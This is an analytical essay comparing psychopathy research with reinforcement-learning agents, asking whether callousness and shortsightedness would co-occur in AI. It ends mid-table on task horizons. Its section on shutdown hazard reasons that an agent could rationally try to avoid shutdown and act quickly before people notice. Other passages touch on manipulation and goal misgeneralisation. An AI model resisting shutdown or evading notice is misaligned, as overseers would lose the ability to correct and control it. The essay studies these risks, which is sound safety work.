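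Mealey argued that the same temperament also keeps a child from acquiring empathy and guilt. In this version of the theory, one inherited temperament causes both shortsightedness and callousness, so shortsightedness has no separate cause. The premise would have to say instead that shortsightedness has a cause specific to humans. That would still help the argument about AI, since a machine has no under-aroused nervous system.

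### Why danger favours early gains

The second theory comes from life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. Where random death is common, an animal that matures slowly may die before it breeds, so selection tends to favour breeding early. Some psychologists think individual people differ in a similar way. They describe psychopathy as a fast life-history strategy, an evolved tendency to favour early reproduction and immediate gains over long-term investment.

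If a person has a 0.9 chance of surviving each year, their chance of being alive to collect a reward in ten years is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The table shows how much of a reward's value remains at different survival rates if death is the only reason to discount it.

| Chance of surviving each year | Reward in 1 year | Reward in 10 years | Reward in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 4% |
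| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

In the most dangerous of these environments, it would take about 287 dollars in ten years to match 100 dollars today, compared with 101 dollars in the safest. As in Sozou's result, described earlier, the survival rate acts as the discount factor γ. Losing a reward in some other way, such as theft or a broken promise, has the same effect as dying before it arrives.

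However, present danger can't explain much of the discounting that psychologists measure. Young adults in rich countries have roughly a 99.9% chance of surviving each year. Someone who takes 50 dollars today over 100 dollars in six months acts as if they had at least an even chance of never collecting the 100 dollars. Few people face anything like that risk of death, although people who have often seen promises broken may reasonably doubt that the money will come. If evolution explains this discounting, something must have shaped people's patience earlier, either in the ancestral past or in childhood.

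According to the childhood version, frequent stress early in life weakens the body's stress response. The child becomes less sensitive to danger and to other people's disapproval, which protects against distress but makes it easier to take risks and exploit others. Here too, a single change would produce both traits.

### Whether psychopathic people live fast

In 2010, psychologists measured psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism in 246 people and compared the results with scores on the Mini-K, a 20-item questionnaire about life-history strategy. Psychopathy was associated with a faster strategy, but to the researchers' surprise, the other two traits were unrelated to life-history strategy. They found the same overall pattern in another 321 people, using longer measures of the three traits, a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later, and questions about risk-taking.

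Later results agree about psychopathy but are less clear about Machiavellianism. The table gives correlations from two groups of students, each drawn from three countries, and from *Fast, but not so Furious* (Horsten, Hilbig and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 869 German adults. Negative numbers mean people with more of the trait lived faster or thought less about the future. The second row comes from the survey on Machiavellianism and the future described earlier.

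| Sample and measure | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 937 students, Mini-K | −0.37 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1,032 students, concern for future consequences | −0.27 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 869 German adults, Mini-K | −0.27 | −0.26 | 0.06 |

Among the students, Machiavellianism predicted nothing further once the analysis controlled for psychopathy. In *I just cannot control myself* (2010), psychopathy was associated with low self-control and discounting of future consequences in both studies, but Machiavellianism was associated with them in only one.

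Manipulative people who are not especially psychopathic generally seem to have roughly ordinary concern for the future. This is a problem for the premise that shortsightedness is part of an evolved cheating strategy, because people who habitually exploit others should be good examples of that strategy.

Another problem is that the Mini-K's questions cover planning and control, avoiding harm, and relationships with parents, relatives and friends. Anyone who plans badly, takes risks and has cold relationships will get a "fast" score, regardless of whether evolution explains those traits. Psychopathic people's fast scores may therefore reflect little more than their psychopathy. *The structure and invariance of human life history indicators* concludes that a single life-history dimension is implausible, and that researchers should stop treating scores of this kind as a measure of life-history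 speed.

Horsten and colleagues measured twelve unpleasant traits, including greed, spite and sadism, and estimated what they have in common, which is roughly a willingness to benefit at other people's expense. This common core had a correlation of about −0.3 with the Mini-K, so the two share only about 9% of their variation. They also cite a 2012 study of two parts of psychopathy, in which the impulsive and antisocial part was associated with a fast strategy and fearless dominance with a slow one.

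### Why the payoff matters for AI

If the evolutionary account is right, selection kept callousness and shortsightedness together because the combination was advantageous. A callous person who took quick gains could exploit trusting strangers, and in a dangerous place had little to lose by ruining relationships that might not last anyway. Neither trait logically implies the other, so a process that selects for something else need not produce both. If developers train an agent to complete projects that take weeks, recklessness will reduce its reward whether or not it cares about anyone.

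But training might still produce both traits together. If developers trained agents mainly on one-off deals with strangers, cheating would be rewarded in every deal, and the agents would have no later rounds in which to suffer for it. They could end up both uncaring and shortsighted, much as some humans did, according to the theory. So the evolutionary account is a reason not to assume that the human combination will reappear, but not a reason to rule it out, since the outcome depends on what the training rewards.

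### Whether an AI would face its own hazard

An AI might also face something like constant danger, since developers can shut down or replace their models. If an agent has a 10% chance of being retired each month, it has only a 28% chance of still running after a year, so a result that it can reach only by running that long keeps 28% of its value. An agent that understood this could have good reason to prefer quick results.

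This works only if the agent's goal depends on its own survival. If the agent wants a factory built, doesn't mind who builds it, and has a 90% chance that any replacement would continue the project, then the risk of the project ending is 1% a month. A factory finished a year from now would be worth 89% as much to the agent as one finished today, so expecting to be replaced would make it only slightly less patient.

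The hazard calculation also assumes that the agent cannot control the danger. An agent with a 10% monthly risk of shutdown can expect to run for about 10 months. If it could cut the risk to 1%, it could expect to run for about 100. A patient agent that valued what it could do in the extra time would have a strong reason to try to avoid shutdown. Taking quick gains would be the better choice only if it could do little about the risk.

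Even an agent that became impatient this way would not have all the failings of psychopaths. It would discount the future steeply, but it could still think before acting, plan its remaining month carefully and learn from its mistakes. It might also act sooner than a patient agent, leaving people less time to notice what it was doing. In people, shortsightedness limits harm partly because it comes with poor planning and impulsive action, but a risk of shutdown would not by itself produce either.

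### Objections to the evolutionary account

The most basic objection is genetic. Zietsch and Sidari (2019), in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, accept that selection can combine traits across species. If large animals do better by investing in their young, then genes for size and genes for parental care will tend to occur in the same species. But individuals within a species interbreed, and each child gets a new mix of its parents' genes, which mostly breaks up any combination that served a parent well. Thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, influence traits like these. In Zietsch and Sidari's simulations, even intense selection for particular combinations produced only a weak correlation, which disappeared as soon as the selection stopped.

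If callousness and shortsightedness depend on different genes, genetic shuffling is a serious problem for the idea that selection brought them together. It is less of a problem for Mealey's version, in which one inherited temperament leads to both, because there is nothing to separate. But in that version shortsightedness has no separate cause. Someone defending the original premise therefore can't easily claim both that shortsightedness has a separate cause and that there is a plausible genetic explanation of why it so often accompanies callousness.

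Perhaps a harsh upbringing produces both traits together in each individual. Stearns and Rodrigues (2020), in *On the use of "life history theory" in evolutionary psychology*, doubt that this follows from the theory about species. How one organism adjusts to its surroundings need not resemble how selection would change the average over generations. Earlier maturity, which psychologists often take as a response to danger, may just result from better food. "Harshness" can also mean a higher death rate, slower growth, lower fertility or more variation in any of these, and each leads to different predictions. The table of survival rates above covers only a constant risk of death, unaffected by age or behaviour.

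Psychologists have also relied on the fast–slow continuum much more heavily than biologists have. In *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, Nettle and Frankenhuis (2020) report that it appeared in all 20 of the recent psychology papers they sampled, but in only 2 of 20 papers on non-human species. Biologists usually want a mathematical model showing that a behaviour would maximise reproductive success before they call it a prediction of the theory, but psychologists have often gone without one. Sear (2020) uses the title *Do human 'life history strategies' exist?* to question whether there is anything to explain. Even Del Giudice (2020), who has used the approach to explain differences between people, acknowledges that researchers have treated tentative hypotheses as established theory.

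The cheating theory has its own difficulties. The clearest examples of frequency-dependent selection are in animals with distinct types, such as the sunfish, whereas psychopathic traits vary by degree. Genetic differences explain an estimated 40 to 60% of the variation in psychopathy, which leaves a large role for the environment. It is also unclear whether cheats would have prospered among human ancestors. In present-day hunter-gatherer camps of 30 or 40 people, everyone depends on sharing food, news spreads quickly, and people shun those who don't cooperate. Nobody has measured psychopathy in societies like these. A reply to Mealey, *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004), argues that at least one other hypothesis explains the same data equally well.

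The most direct test would be whether psychopathic people leave more descendants. Most studies measure something easier, such as number of sexual partners, and the few that count children have conflicting results. Some find that only the interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, are associated with having more children. Impulsive and antisocial traits are associated with illness and early death, both for the people who have them and for their children. If those results hold up, manipulation may have helped people reproduce while recklessness mostly hindered them. Selection would then not have favored the combination, and the shortsightedness would need some other explanation.

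One possible explanation is that psychopathy is a disorder. Nadelhoffer and Sinnott-Armstrong take this view, and Jurjako argues against it in *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?* The dispute depends partly on what counts as a disorder. Jurjako uses the philosopher Jerome Wakefield's definition, under which a condition is a disorder if it is harmful and some part of the mind fails to do what it evolved to do. Psychopathic people process emotion and direct their attention in unusual ways, but Jurjako argues that these differences may not be malfunctions, because they could be part of a strategy that succeeds in harsh environments.

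Evidence about relatives gives some support to that reply. In the case files of 289 violent men, those with higher scores on the psychopathy checklist tended to have victims less closely related to them. An evolved strategy would be expected to spare relatives, and a general malfunction would not obviously have that effect. But robbery and similar crimes mostly involve strangers, so the same pattern could appear if men with higher scores preferred those crimes.

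Harmful mutations often affect several traits at once, which may be why most psychiatric disorders tend to occur together (Zietsch and Sidari). If psychopathy is a disorder, callousness and shortsightedness could overlap for the same reason, even if the combination never benefited anyone.

### If the evolutionary account is wrong

The evolutionary account is plausible in parts but poorly supported as a whole, and the argument about AI would be stronger without it. The argument requires only that the shortsightedness often found in callous people comes from something an uncaring AI could lack. That could be harmful mutations or the lasting effects of a stressful childhood on the body's stress response. If either were the cause, the evolutionary explanation would be wrong, but the cause would still be peculiar to humans, and a machine would be no more likely to share it than to share an evolved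 adaptation.

The argument would be weaker if callousness itself caused shortsightedness. A person who feels nothing for strangers might, for the same reason, feel nothing for their future self, and any mind that doesn't care about others could then be shortsighted too. The argument would also be weaker if, as some psychologists think, both traits come from a missing emotion. An AI has no human emotions, so the question would be whether something else in its design serves the same function as that emotion.

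## Explanations that tie poor foresight to missing emotion

Many people with psychopathy feel unusually little fear or guilt, and some psychologists think this makes them both callous and shortsighted. These psychologists propose several mechanisms, some of which an AI could share more easily than others.

### Fear and punishment

In one experiment, the psychologist David Lykken taught people to associate a signal with electric shocks. Psychopathic participants sweated less than others when the signal appeared and were worse at avoiding responses that brought punishment. These findings led to the low-fear hypothesis, which treats a weak reaction to threats as the core of psychopathy.

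Such weak reactions could make a child callous. Most children find another child's crying unpleasant, so hitting someone and seeing tears is a small punishment. After this happens enough times, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too. A child who barely reacts to tears never develops that aversion. *Notes on Psychopathy* includes some supporting evidence from Blair and colleagues. When psychopathic adults, and children with similar traits, explain why it is wrong to harm someone, they mention the victim less often than other people do. Parenting that encourages empathy makes antisocial behaviour less likely in most children, but not in children with the emotional traits of psychopathy.

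The same weak reactions could make a person shortsighted, because memories of past punishment would do little to deter them. In one early experiment, participants chose between an electric shock now and one later. Non-psychopathic participants took the immediate shock 82% of the time, and psychopathic participants took it 56% of the time. Most people probably wanted to get the shock over with because waiting is unpleasant, even though ordinary discounting would favour delaying it. Someone who feels no dread has little reason to prefer either option.

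Blair and colleagues tested learning from punishment with a computer game in which eight numbers each appeared ten times. Each time, players decided whether to press a key. Pressing for four of the numbers won 2,000, 1,400, 700 or 1 point, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Psychopathic players learned to press for the winning numbers about as well as other people. But they pressed more often for the losing numbers, and they were no better at avoiding large losses than small ones.

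Physical pain may follow the same pattern. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, cites a study in which psychopathic people tolerated more pain than others, and this tolerance was correlated with indifference to other people's pain. We would expect this result if a single deficit caused both traits, but a correlation can't establish that.

### Attention to reward

Newman has a different explanation for why psychopathic people learn poorly from punishment. In his card game, winning cards become rarer as play continues. If each card wins or loses one point, a player who stops when only half the cards are winning has about 30 points, and one who plays to the end has none. Psychopathic players tend to keep going. But Newman, Patterson and Kosson found in 1987 that psychopathic players did about as well as others when everyone had to wait five seconds after each result before choosing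 again. If they simply didn't mind losing, the wait should not have helped much.

Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) describe the explanation Newman's group prefers, which is that once psychopathic people are pursuing a reward, they pause less after a punishment and so are less likely to learn from it. Newman, Widom and Nathan had already found that the problem appears mainly when people must hold back a response that has been rewarded.

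This account is less of a problem for the argument about AI, because it explains shortsightedness much better than callousness. A person intent on a goal might fail to notice that someone is upset, but a five-second pause seems unlikely to make them care. If attention causes the shortsightedness and something else causes most of the callousness, the two traits have separate causes.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either account. When antisocial offenders with psychopathy made punished errors during a brain scan, two brain regions responded more strongly than usual, which counts against the view that punishment barely registers with them. In an older study, 44 psychopathic prisoners were no more likely than 14 other prisoners to persist with wrong responses. Dargis, Wolf and Koenigs point out in *Reversal learning deficits in criminal offenders* that earlier studies of such learning problems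 had not considered drug use or childhood maltreatment, or examined which psychopathic traits accompany the problems. Some of what looks like missing emotion may therefore result from drug use or maltreatment.

### Whether a machine would learn from losses

Weak learning from punishment is easy to reproduce in a machine. Suppose an agent has learned to expect each card to win a point, and then every card starts to lose one. After each loss, the agent moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. If the fraction is 30%, the estimate becomes negative after two losses and the agent stops playing. If it is 5%, the agent stops after 14.

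That fraction has no connection to callousness, since it would work the same way whether the points stood for the agent's own winnings or a stranger's welfare. Most reinforcement learners also treat a punishment as a negative reward and learn from both with the same mechanism, so they have no separate fear system that could fail. Developers would have a strong incentive to fix an agent that kept playing despite repeated losses, because it would be bad at its job.

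An agent might still fail to learn from punishment for reasons other than missing emotion. Many language models stop learning when their training ends, so a model that makes a serious mistake in one conversation may make it again in the next. That is a form of shortsightedness, but a model that cared about others would have it too if it had the same design.

### Damasio's patient Elliot

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave emotion a broader role in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, which describes a patient called Elliot. Elliot had been a successful businessman before a brain tumour damaged his frontal lobes. After surgeons removed the tumour, he still did well on intelligence tests but felt very little. According to Nerantzi's summary, trivial decisions paralysed him, he took irrational risks, and he became impatient for rewards. Damasio suspected that Elliot's cold-blooded reasoning kept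 him from giving different options different values and made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat."

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When an action turns out badly, the brain links it to the unpleasant bodily state that followed. If the person later considers the same action, part of that state returns and draws attention to the bad outcome. People can therefore reject most bad options quickly and reason carefully about the few options left. Without these signals, someone could list the options and predict the consequences of each, but none would feel better or worse than the others.

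If good decisions require feelings, an AI without them might have the same problem as Elliot. That problem would be much more general than weak fear, since the AI would have trouble ranking any options.

Some offenders do resemble patients with this kind of brain damage. *Notes on Psychopathy* had reported normal scores on tests without emotional content, but some offenders do poorly on betting tasks. In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, men with antisocial personality disorder took longer to decide as the odds got worse, so they evidently understood the risk. They still made worse decisions than non-offenders, though they were no more impulsive. Offenders with and without psychopathy had much the same results, so the emotional deficits specific to psychopathy were probably not the main reason for the poor decisions.

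Psychopathic people also differ from brain-damaged patients in their aggression. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes often lash out when frustrated or threatened. Psychopathic people more often use aggression to get money or respect, and someone who hurts people to get money evidently values some outcomes above others. Callousness therefore doesn't seem to require anything like Elliot's general loss of preferences.

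Nerantzi distinguishes moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, from emotion in general, and argues that psychopaths and AIs both lack the moral ones but can still pursue their goals rationally. The distinction is useful, but it can't show whether moral emotions and other emotions are usually impaired together. Nerantzi compares AIs with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous but not especially impulsive, so they are competent partly by definition.

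### Values without feelings

An agent can lack care for others, or it can lack a working system for valuing anything. A simple formula separates the two:

value of an action = s × (benefit to the agent + w × benefit to others)

Here w is the weight the agent gives to other people, and s is how strongly values influence its choices. A callous agent has w = 0, and an agent like Elliot has s close to 0. Suppose three options benefit the agent by 3, 2 and 1 points, and the first also harms someone else by 5. The table uses a common rule for imperfect choosers, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to the power of its value.

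| Agent | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, working values (w = 1, s = 1) | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Callous, working values (w = 0, s = 1) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Caring, flat values (w = 1, s = 0.1) | 26% | 39% | 35% |
| Callous, flat values (w = 0, s = 0.1) | 37% | 33% | 30% |

The callous agent with working values does harm but chooses about as decisively as the caring one. The agents with flat values choose almost at random, whether or not they care about others. In this model, at least, an agent can rank its options without caring.

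Many reinforcement learners rank their options by a learned estimate of future reward. This estimate lets a distant consequence affect a present choice, which is much of what dread or hope does for a person. Nerantzi lists six parts of an emotion in the example of a hiker who meets a bear. The hiker judges the bear dangerous, feels their heart speed up, has an unpleasant feeling, changes expression, wants to flee and focuses on escape. An artificial agent could judge the danger, tend to move away and focus on escape without the other three parts. If the three it has are enough for good decisions, an agent doesn't need feelings to have foresight.

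There are some problems with this reply:

- Not every trained agent has such an estimate. Some methods train an agent without one, and others use it only during training and then discard it. The finished agent may have learned which actions to take without keeping any separate judgement of how things are likely to turn out.
- The estimate may be reliable only in situations similar to those in training. Human fear is often inaccurate, but it extends to many new dangers. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent might give every option about the same value, or confidently prefer a terrible one.
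- Predicting consequences well doesn't guarantee acting on the predictions. Elliot could reason about his options, and the offenders in the betting task recognised bad odds. A language model could likewise write an accurate warning about a plan and then carry the plan out.

All three problems could affect caring agents as much as callous ones. They are good reasons to doubt that every AI will have foresight, but not to expect less foresight from an AI that doesn't care about others. That expectation would be justified only if the same part of the AI produced both care and foresight.

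### The future self as another person

The philosopher Derek Parfit connected foresight to concern for others more directly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in a person's survival is how strongly their memories, intentions and character connect them to someone in the future. These connections weaken with time. Parfit imagined a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer fifty years later. The boy's attitude to his future self is in some ways like his attitude to other people.

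If people think of their future selves as strangers, anyone who cares nothing for strangers should also be impatient. The formula for social discounting gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose someone feels as close to their self ten years from now as to the twentieth person on a list of the 100 people closest to them. If k, the rate at which they discount benefits to more distant people, is 0.05, they would value a benefit to that future self at half its full value. If they became more selfish towards other people and k rose to 0.1, they would value it at a third, which would make them less patient.

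In one study, the psychologist Hal Hershfield asked people to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, to show how similar and connected they felt to their future selves. Those who chose more overlap were more patient about money and had saved more. In another study, participants saw themselves in virtual reality and then divided $1,000 among several uses. Those who saw a digitally aged version of themselves put about twice as much into retirement savings as those who saw themselves at their present age. Hershfield and colleagues also found that people who felt little connection to their future selves were more willing to behave unethically.

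These results suggest that patience depends partly on how people think about their future selves, but they don't show that callousness makes people less patient. A callous person could be indifferent to strangers and still feel closely connected to the person they will be in ten years. Most people treat their own future very differently from a stranger's.

### Disrupting generosity and patience together

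More direct evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Soutschek, Ruff and colleagues (2016), in *Brain stimulation reveals crucial role of overcoming self-centeredness in self-control*. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that helps people take other people's perspectives. Some participants received 40 seconds of stimulation there, and a control group received it elsewhere on the head. Everyone then spent about 30 minutes on three tasks:

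- In the generosity task, which was much like the one in Nero and colleagues' study, they chose between keeping money and sharing it.
- In the patience task, they chose between up to 160 Swiss francs immediately and 160 francs after a delay of 3 to 18 months.
- In the perspective task, they reported how many red dots an avatar could see.

People whose region was disrupted shared less, took the immediate money more often and found it harder to adopt the avatar's viewpoint. *Thinking about others and the future* reports that participants who found it harder to set aside their own viewpoint also tended to be less patient. In a University of Zurich announcement, Soutschek suggested that the region may represent "the own future self like another person."

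The experiment is the best evidence that one mechanism can affect both generosity and patience, because the researchers changed brain activity rather than only comparing different people. But later results have made the explanation less clear. In *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2020) tested 60 people, who chose between 10 francs today and 10 to 20 francs after up to 180 days. Stimulation had no detectable effect on k. It did increase another measure, which mainly reflects discounting over long delays, but this result was significant only in a one-sided test, which looked for an effect in the predicted direction. A standard two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

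The same participants also judged whether events such as their wedding lay in the past or the future, either from today's viewpoint or from eight years ahead. Compared with stimulation elsewhere, disrupting the region slowed judgements about future events relative to past ones. The researchers now think the region helps people focus on future events. This function is broader than caring about one's future self, and a callous person might have no trouble focusing on the future.

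The findings on generosity are mixed as well. *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (Soutschek and Mattes, 2025) combined 94 papers with 4,073 participants. Stimulating the region changed social decisions and people's ability to distinguish their own perspective from someone else's by 0.36 standard deviations each. The effect on empathy was only 0.17 and not statistically significant, although few studies had measured it. In *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders*, inhibiting the region even led people to make fairer offers in a bargaining game. *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict* raises the possibility that the region detects when moral and material values conflict.

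If disrupting the region mainly makes it harder to take another viewpoint, the experiment is weak evidence about callousness, since skilled manipulators take other people's viewpoints all the time. The evidence on psychopathic traits also fits poorly with a single capacity underlying both patience and concern for others. In Nero and colleagues' study, highly psychopathic adults were far more selfish towards other people, whereas West and colleagues found only weak links between psychopathic traits and impatience. The two studies used different people and measures, so the comparison is rough, but a strong shared cause should have produced larger differences in patience.

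An artificial agent needs this mechanism even less. A reinforcement learner's objective adds up rewards from later steps, whether or not the agent identifies with whatever will receive them. The factory-building agent described earlier can plan for next year without thinking about its future self.

Parfit's idea might apply to one kind of AI, a model that wants something for itself but regards each conversation as a separate life. It might care as little about later copies of itself as about people, and would then have little reason to give up anything now to benefit those copies. Callousness would make such a model shortsighted, but only because of an unusual combination of a self-centred goal and a narrow idea of the self.

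### A proposal for AI designers

A writer on LessWrong drew on some of this psychology to propose that psychopathy largely comes from two deficits, and that designers should avoid building either into an AI that acts on its own. One is a failure of automatic theory of mind, the tendency to register without effort what other people see, think or feel. The other is poor avoidance learning, which means failing to stop doing things that bring punishment.

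The evidence for the first deficit comes from an experiment with 106 male prisoners. Each saw a picture of an avatar and some dots, and reported how many dots he or the avatar could see. Most people take longer to report their own count when the avatar can see a different number, because the avatar's view distracts them. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were less distracted. They could still take the avatar's perspective when asked, so they seemed to lack the habit more than the ability. Their own view interfered with their reports of the avatar's view about as much as it did for other prisoners. The stimulation experiment had increased this interference by disrupting the temporo-parietal junction, so it did not simply make people more like psychopaths.

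For AI, the writer recommended training models to predict what people value, feeding those predictions into the agent's decisions, and making sure the agent could never skip that step. The avoidance deficit was harder to translate into a design. The writer suggested that human brains handle rewards and punishments with partly separate systems, while most reinforcement learning uses a single reward signal. As agents learn more continuously and pursue several goals at once, learning from rewards and learning from punishments may separate in machines too, and designers would then need to ensure that both work.

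The first recommendation may not be enough to make an agent care. An agent that always predicts how its actions will affect people could ignore those predictions or use them to manipulate people more effectively. Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, gave 92 healthy adults a film-based test of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. The meaner participants did better, partly because they were less likely to read too much into what they saw. This result conflicts with the meta-analysis of 42 studies described earlier.

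A commenter objected to the word "deficit" because a psychopath's brain might work unusually in some ways without being broken. Psychopathic players might have lost points in Blair's game because they enjoyed pressing the key to see what would happen, and their indifference to losses might help them in a game that rewarded boldness. The commenter suggested that weak reactions to other people could explain most of the callousness, while low arousal, which Mealey blamed for both traits, could explain much of the recklessness. The two traits might overlap without being the same.

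Both the post and the comment therefore attribute callousness and shortsightedness to largely different causes, which supports the argument that an AI could have one without the other. The order in which developers fix the two problems could also matter a great deal. Developers have commercial reasons to make an agent learn from its mistakes. If they manage that before they can make it care about people, they will have removed the weakness that limits the harm many psychopaths do.

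## What sets how far ahead a trained agent looks

In reinforcement learning, the developer sets a number that determines how much the future counts. This is the most direct support for the argument's third premise, that training sets how far ahead an AI looks. But other parts of training matter too, and the finished agent may pursue outcomes nearer or further off than those that counted in training.

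### Care and patience in the objective

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps and receives a reward r_t at each step t. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the expected value (the average over everything that might happen) of this sum:

J = Σ γ^t r_t = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

To see where care would come in, we can split the reward into two parts:

r_t = own_t + w × others_t

Here own_t is the agent's own gain at step t, others_t is the gain or loss to other people, and w, as before, is the weight on other people. Putting this into the sum gives:

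J = Σ γ^t own_t + w × Σ γ^t others_t

A callous agent has w = 0, which removes the second sum. The first sum stays as it was, with the same γ.

Suppose an agent can take 10 points now, wait 200 steps for 100 points, or wait 200 steps for 120 points in a way that makes other people lose 50. The table shows what each option is worth to a caring agent (w = 1) and a callous one (w = 0).

| Agent | γ | 10 now | 100 later | 120 later, with harm | Choice |
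|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.9 | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10 now |
| Callous | 0.9 | 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10 now |
| Caring | 0.99 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 100 later |
| Callous | 0.99 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 120 later, with harm |
| Caring | 0.999 | 10 | 82 | 57 | 100 later |
| Callous | 0.999 | 10 | 82 | 98 | 120 later, with harm |

At γ = 0.9, both agents take the 10 points. At the higher values, both wait, and they differ only in whether they accept the harm. Removing care changes what the agent is willing to do to people, but in this example it doesn't change how long the agent will wait.

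A common summary of γ is the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 steps for 0.99 and 1,000 steps for 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, with a bit more than a third of the total weight. The horizon in clock time depends on how long a step is, so 1,000 steps is 20 seconds for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second and nearly three years for an agent that makes one a day.

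The effects of the two settings can still be confused. Because γ also applies to other people's welfare, an impatient agent will ignore harm that comes late, even if w is 1. If taking the 10 points made other people lose 1,000 points 200 steps later, a caring agent with γ = 0.9 would take them anyway and look callous. Care can also make an agent look more patient. A caring agent with γ = 0.999 would give up the 10 points so that other people could gain 100 points 200 steps later, but a callous agent with the same γ would not. Someone who saw only which agent took the 10 points might wrongly conclude that the callous one discounted the future more.

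A large w does not guarantee care in the ordinary sense either. Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that a powerful AI might respond to a reward for other people's pleasure by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes would add a second reward modelled on the human desire for approval, which leads people to take pride in being honest and to respect what others want. It is still unclear how the two rewards would work together in a very powerful AI. So developers can set γ directly, but nobody knows how to specify others_t.

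Evolution had no such separate controls. Byrnes explains in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026; RL is reinforcement learning) that evolution arrived at human drives by trying out huge numbers of different learning systems. Large training runs are too expensive for AI developers to do the same, so they write the reward themselves and use trial and error only for a few remaining settings, usually including γ. So even if evolution favoured callousness and impatience together, a developer who raises γ to improve the agent's performance does not change w.

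### Episodes, value estimates and planning

Developers usually divide training into episodes, such as one game or one attempt at a coding task. The total reward that the agent is trained to maximize leaves out anything that would come after the episode ends. If episodes last 50 steps, a reward 200 steps away doesn't count, even with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they often give one score at the end of each attempt and don't discount it (γ = 1). The length of the attempt then sets the training horizon, which is how far ahead the training objective counts the consequences of an action.

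The agent also has to discover that an early action led to a late reward. Many agents use the learned estimates of future reward described earlier, with one for each situation. After each step, the agent corrects its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far each correction moves the estimate, and "next estimate" is the estimate for the situation the agent has just entered. For example, suppose an agent walks through a corridor of five rooms and gets 100 points for leaving the last one, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. On the first run, it learns only that the last room is worth 100. On the second, it learns that the fourth room is worth 90, because that room leads to the last one. It learns that the first room is worth about 66 only on the fifth run.

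With 200 rooms, this simple method would need 200 runs, although better methods pass credit back through many rooms at once. Until the reward affects the value estimate for the first room, the agent may behave there as if the reward didn't exist, however high its γ. This shortsightedness comes from lack of experience, and more training could fix it.

Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to test plans before acting. How far ahead they can usefully plan depends on how accurate the model is. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a 200-step prediction has a 13% chance of being right throughout. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 82%. These percentages match the discounting figures because both calculations multiply by the same number, 0.99 or 0.999, at every step. An agent that values the future highly but predicts it badly may therefore act much like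 one that doesn't value it.

Checking progress and replanning along the way helps, but long searches also tend to find plans that exploit errors in the model, as a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out. Such a plan can score very well without working in reality.

All these influences would work the same way at w = 0. Callous and caring agents both need long enough episodes, enough experience and an accurate model to look far ahead.

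### What the agent itself pursues

The premise is better supported as a claim about the training objective than about the agent's own goals. An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future its goals extend. Training influences this horizon, but several factors can make it shorter or longer than the training horizon.

A trained agent might not look as far ahead as its training tasks ran, because agents tend to pick up goals that are easy to learn and closely tied to the reward. Byrnes gives the example of rewarding an AI when its supervisor smiles, in the hope that it will learn to be nice. The smile comes just before the reward and is simpler to learn, so Byrnes expects the AI to want smiles. Similarly, an agent trained on year-long projects might come to want good quarterly reviews, if those came before its rewards.

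An agent might also value a way of acting more than any future result. The commenter who warned about errors in the model also noted that a planning agent maximises its own internal evaluation, which could in principle depend on learned concepts such as obedience, prudence or promise-keeping. An agent could learn over long episodes to want to keep its promises and still be concerned mostly with what it is doing now.

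An agent's goals could also extend further into the future than its training tasks. Suppose developers train an agent on coding tasks that take a day, and score it on whether the software works that evening. It might learn to want a passing score that evening, or to want the software to keep working for years. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during the day, developers can't tell them apart from the score. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent carries the wrong goal from training into new situations. Developers can deliberately keep the training horizon short to try to control this, but that alone does not guarantee short-term goals.

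### The length of task that models can finish

Researchers have much better measurements of an agent's task horizon than of how far ahead it looks. The task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete reliably. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

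METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they finish. An agent also can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row, because METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

| Model | Released | Approximate human time for tasks it can finish |
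|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
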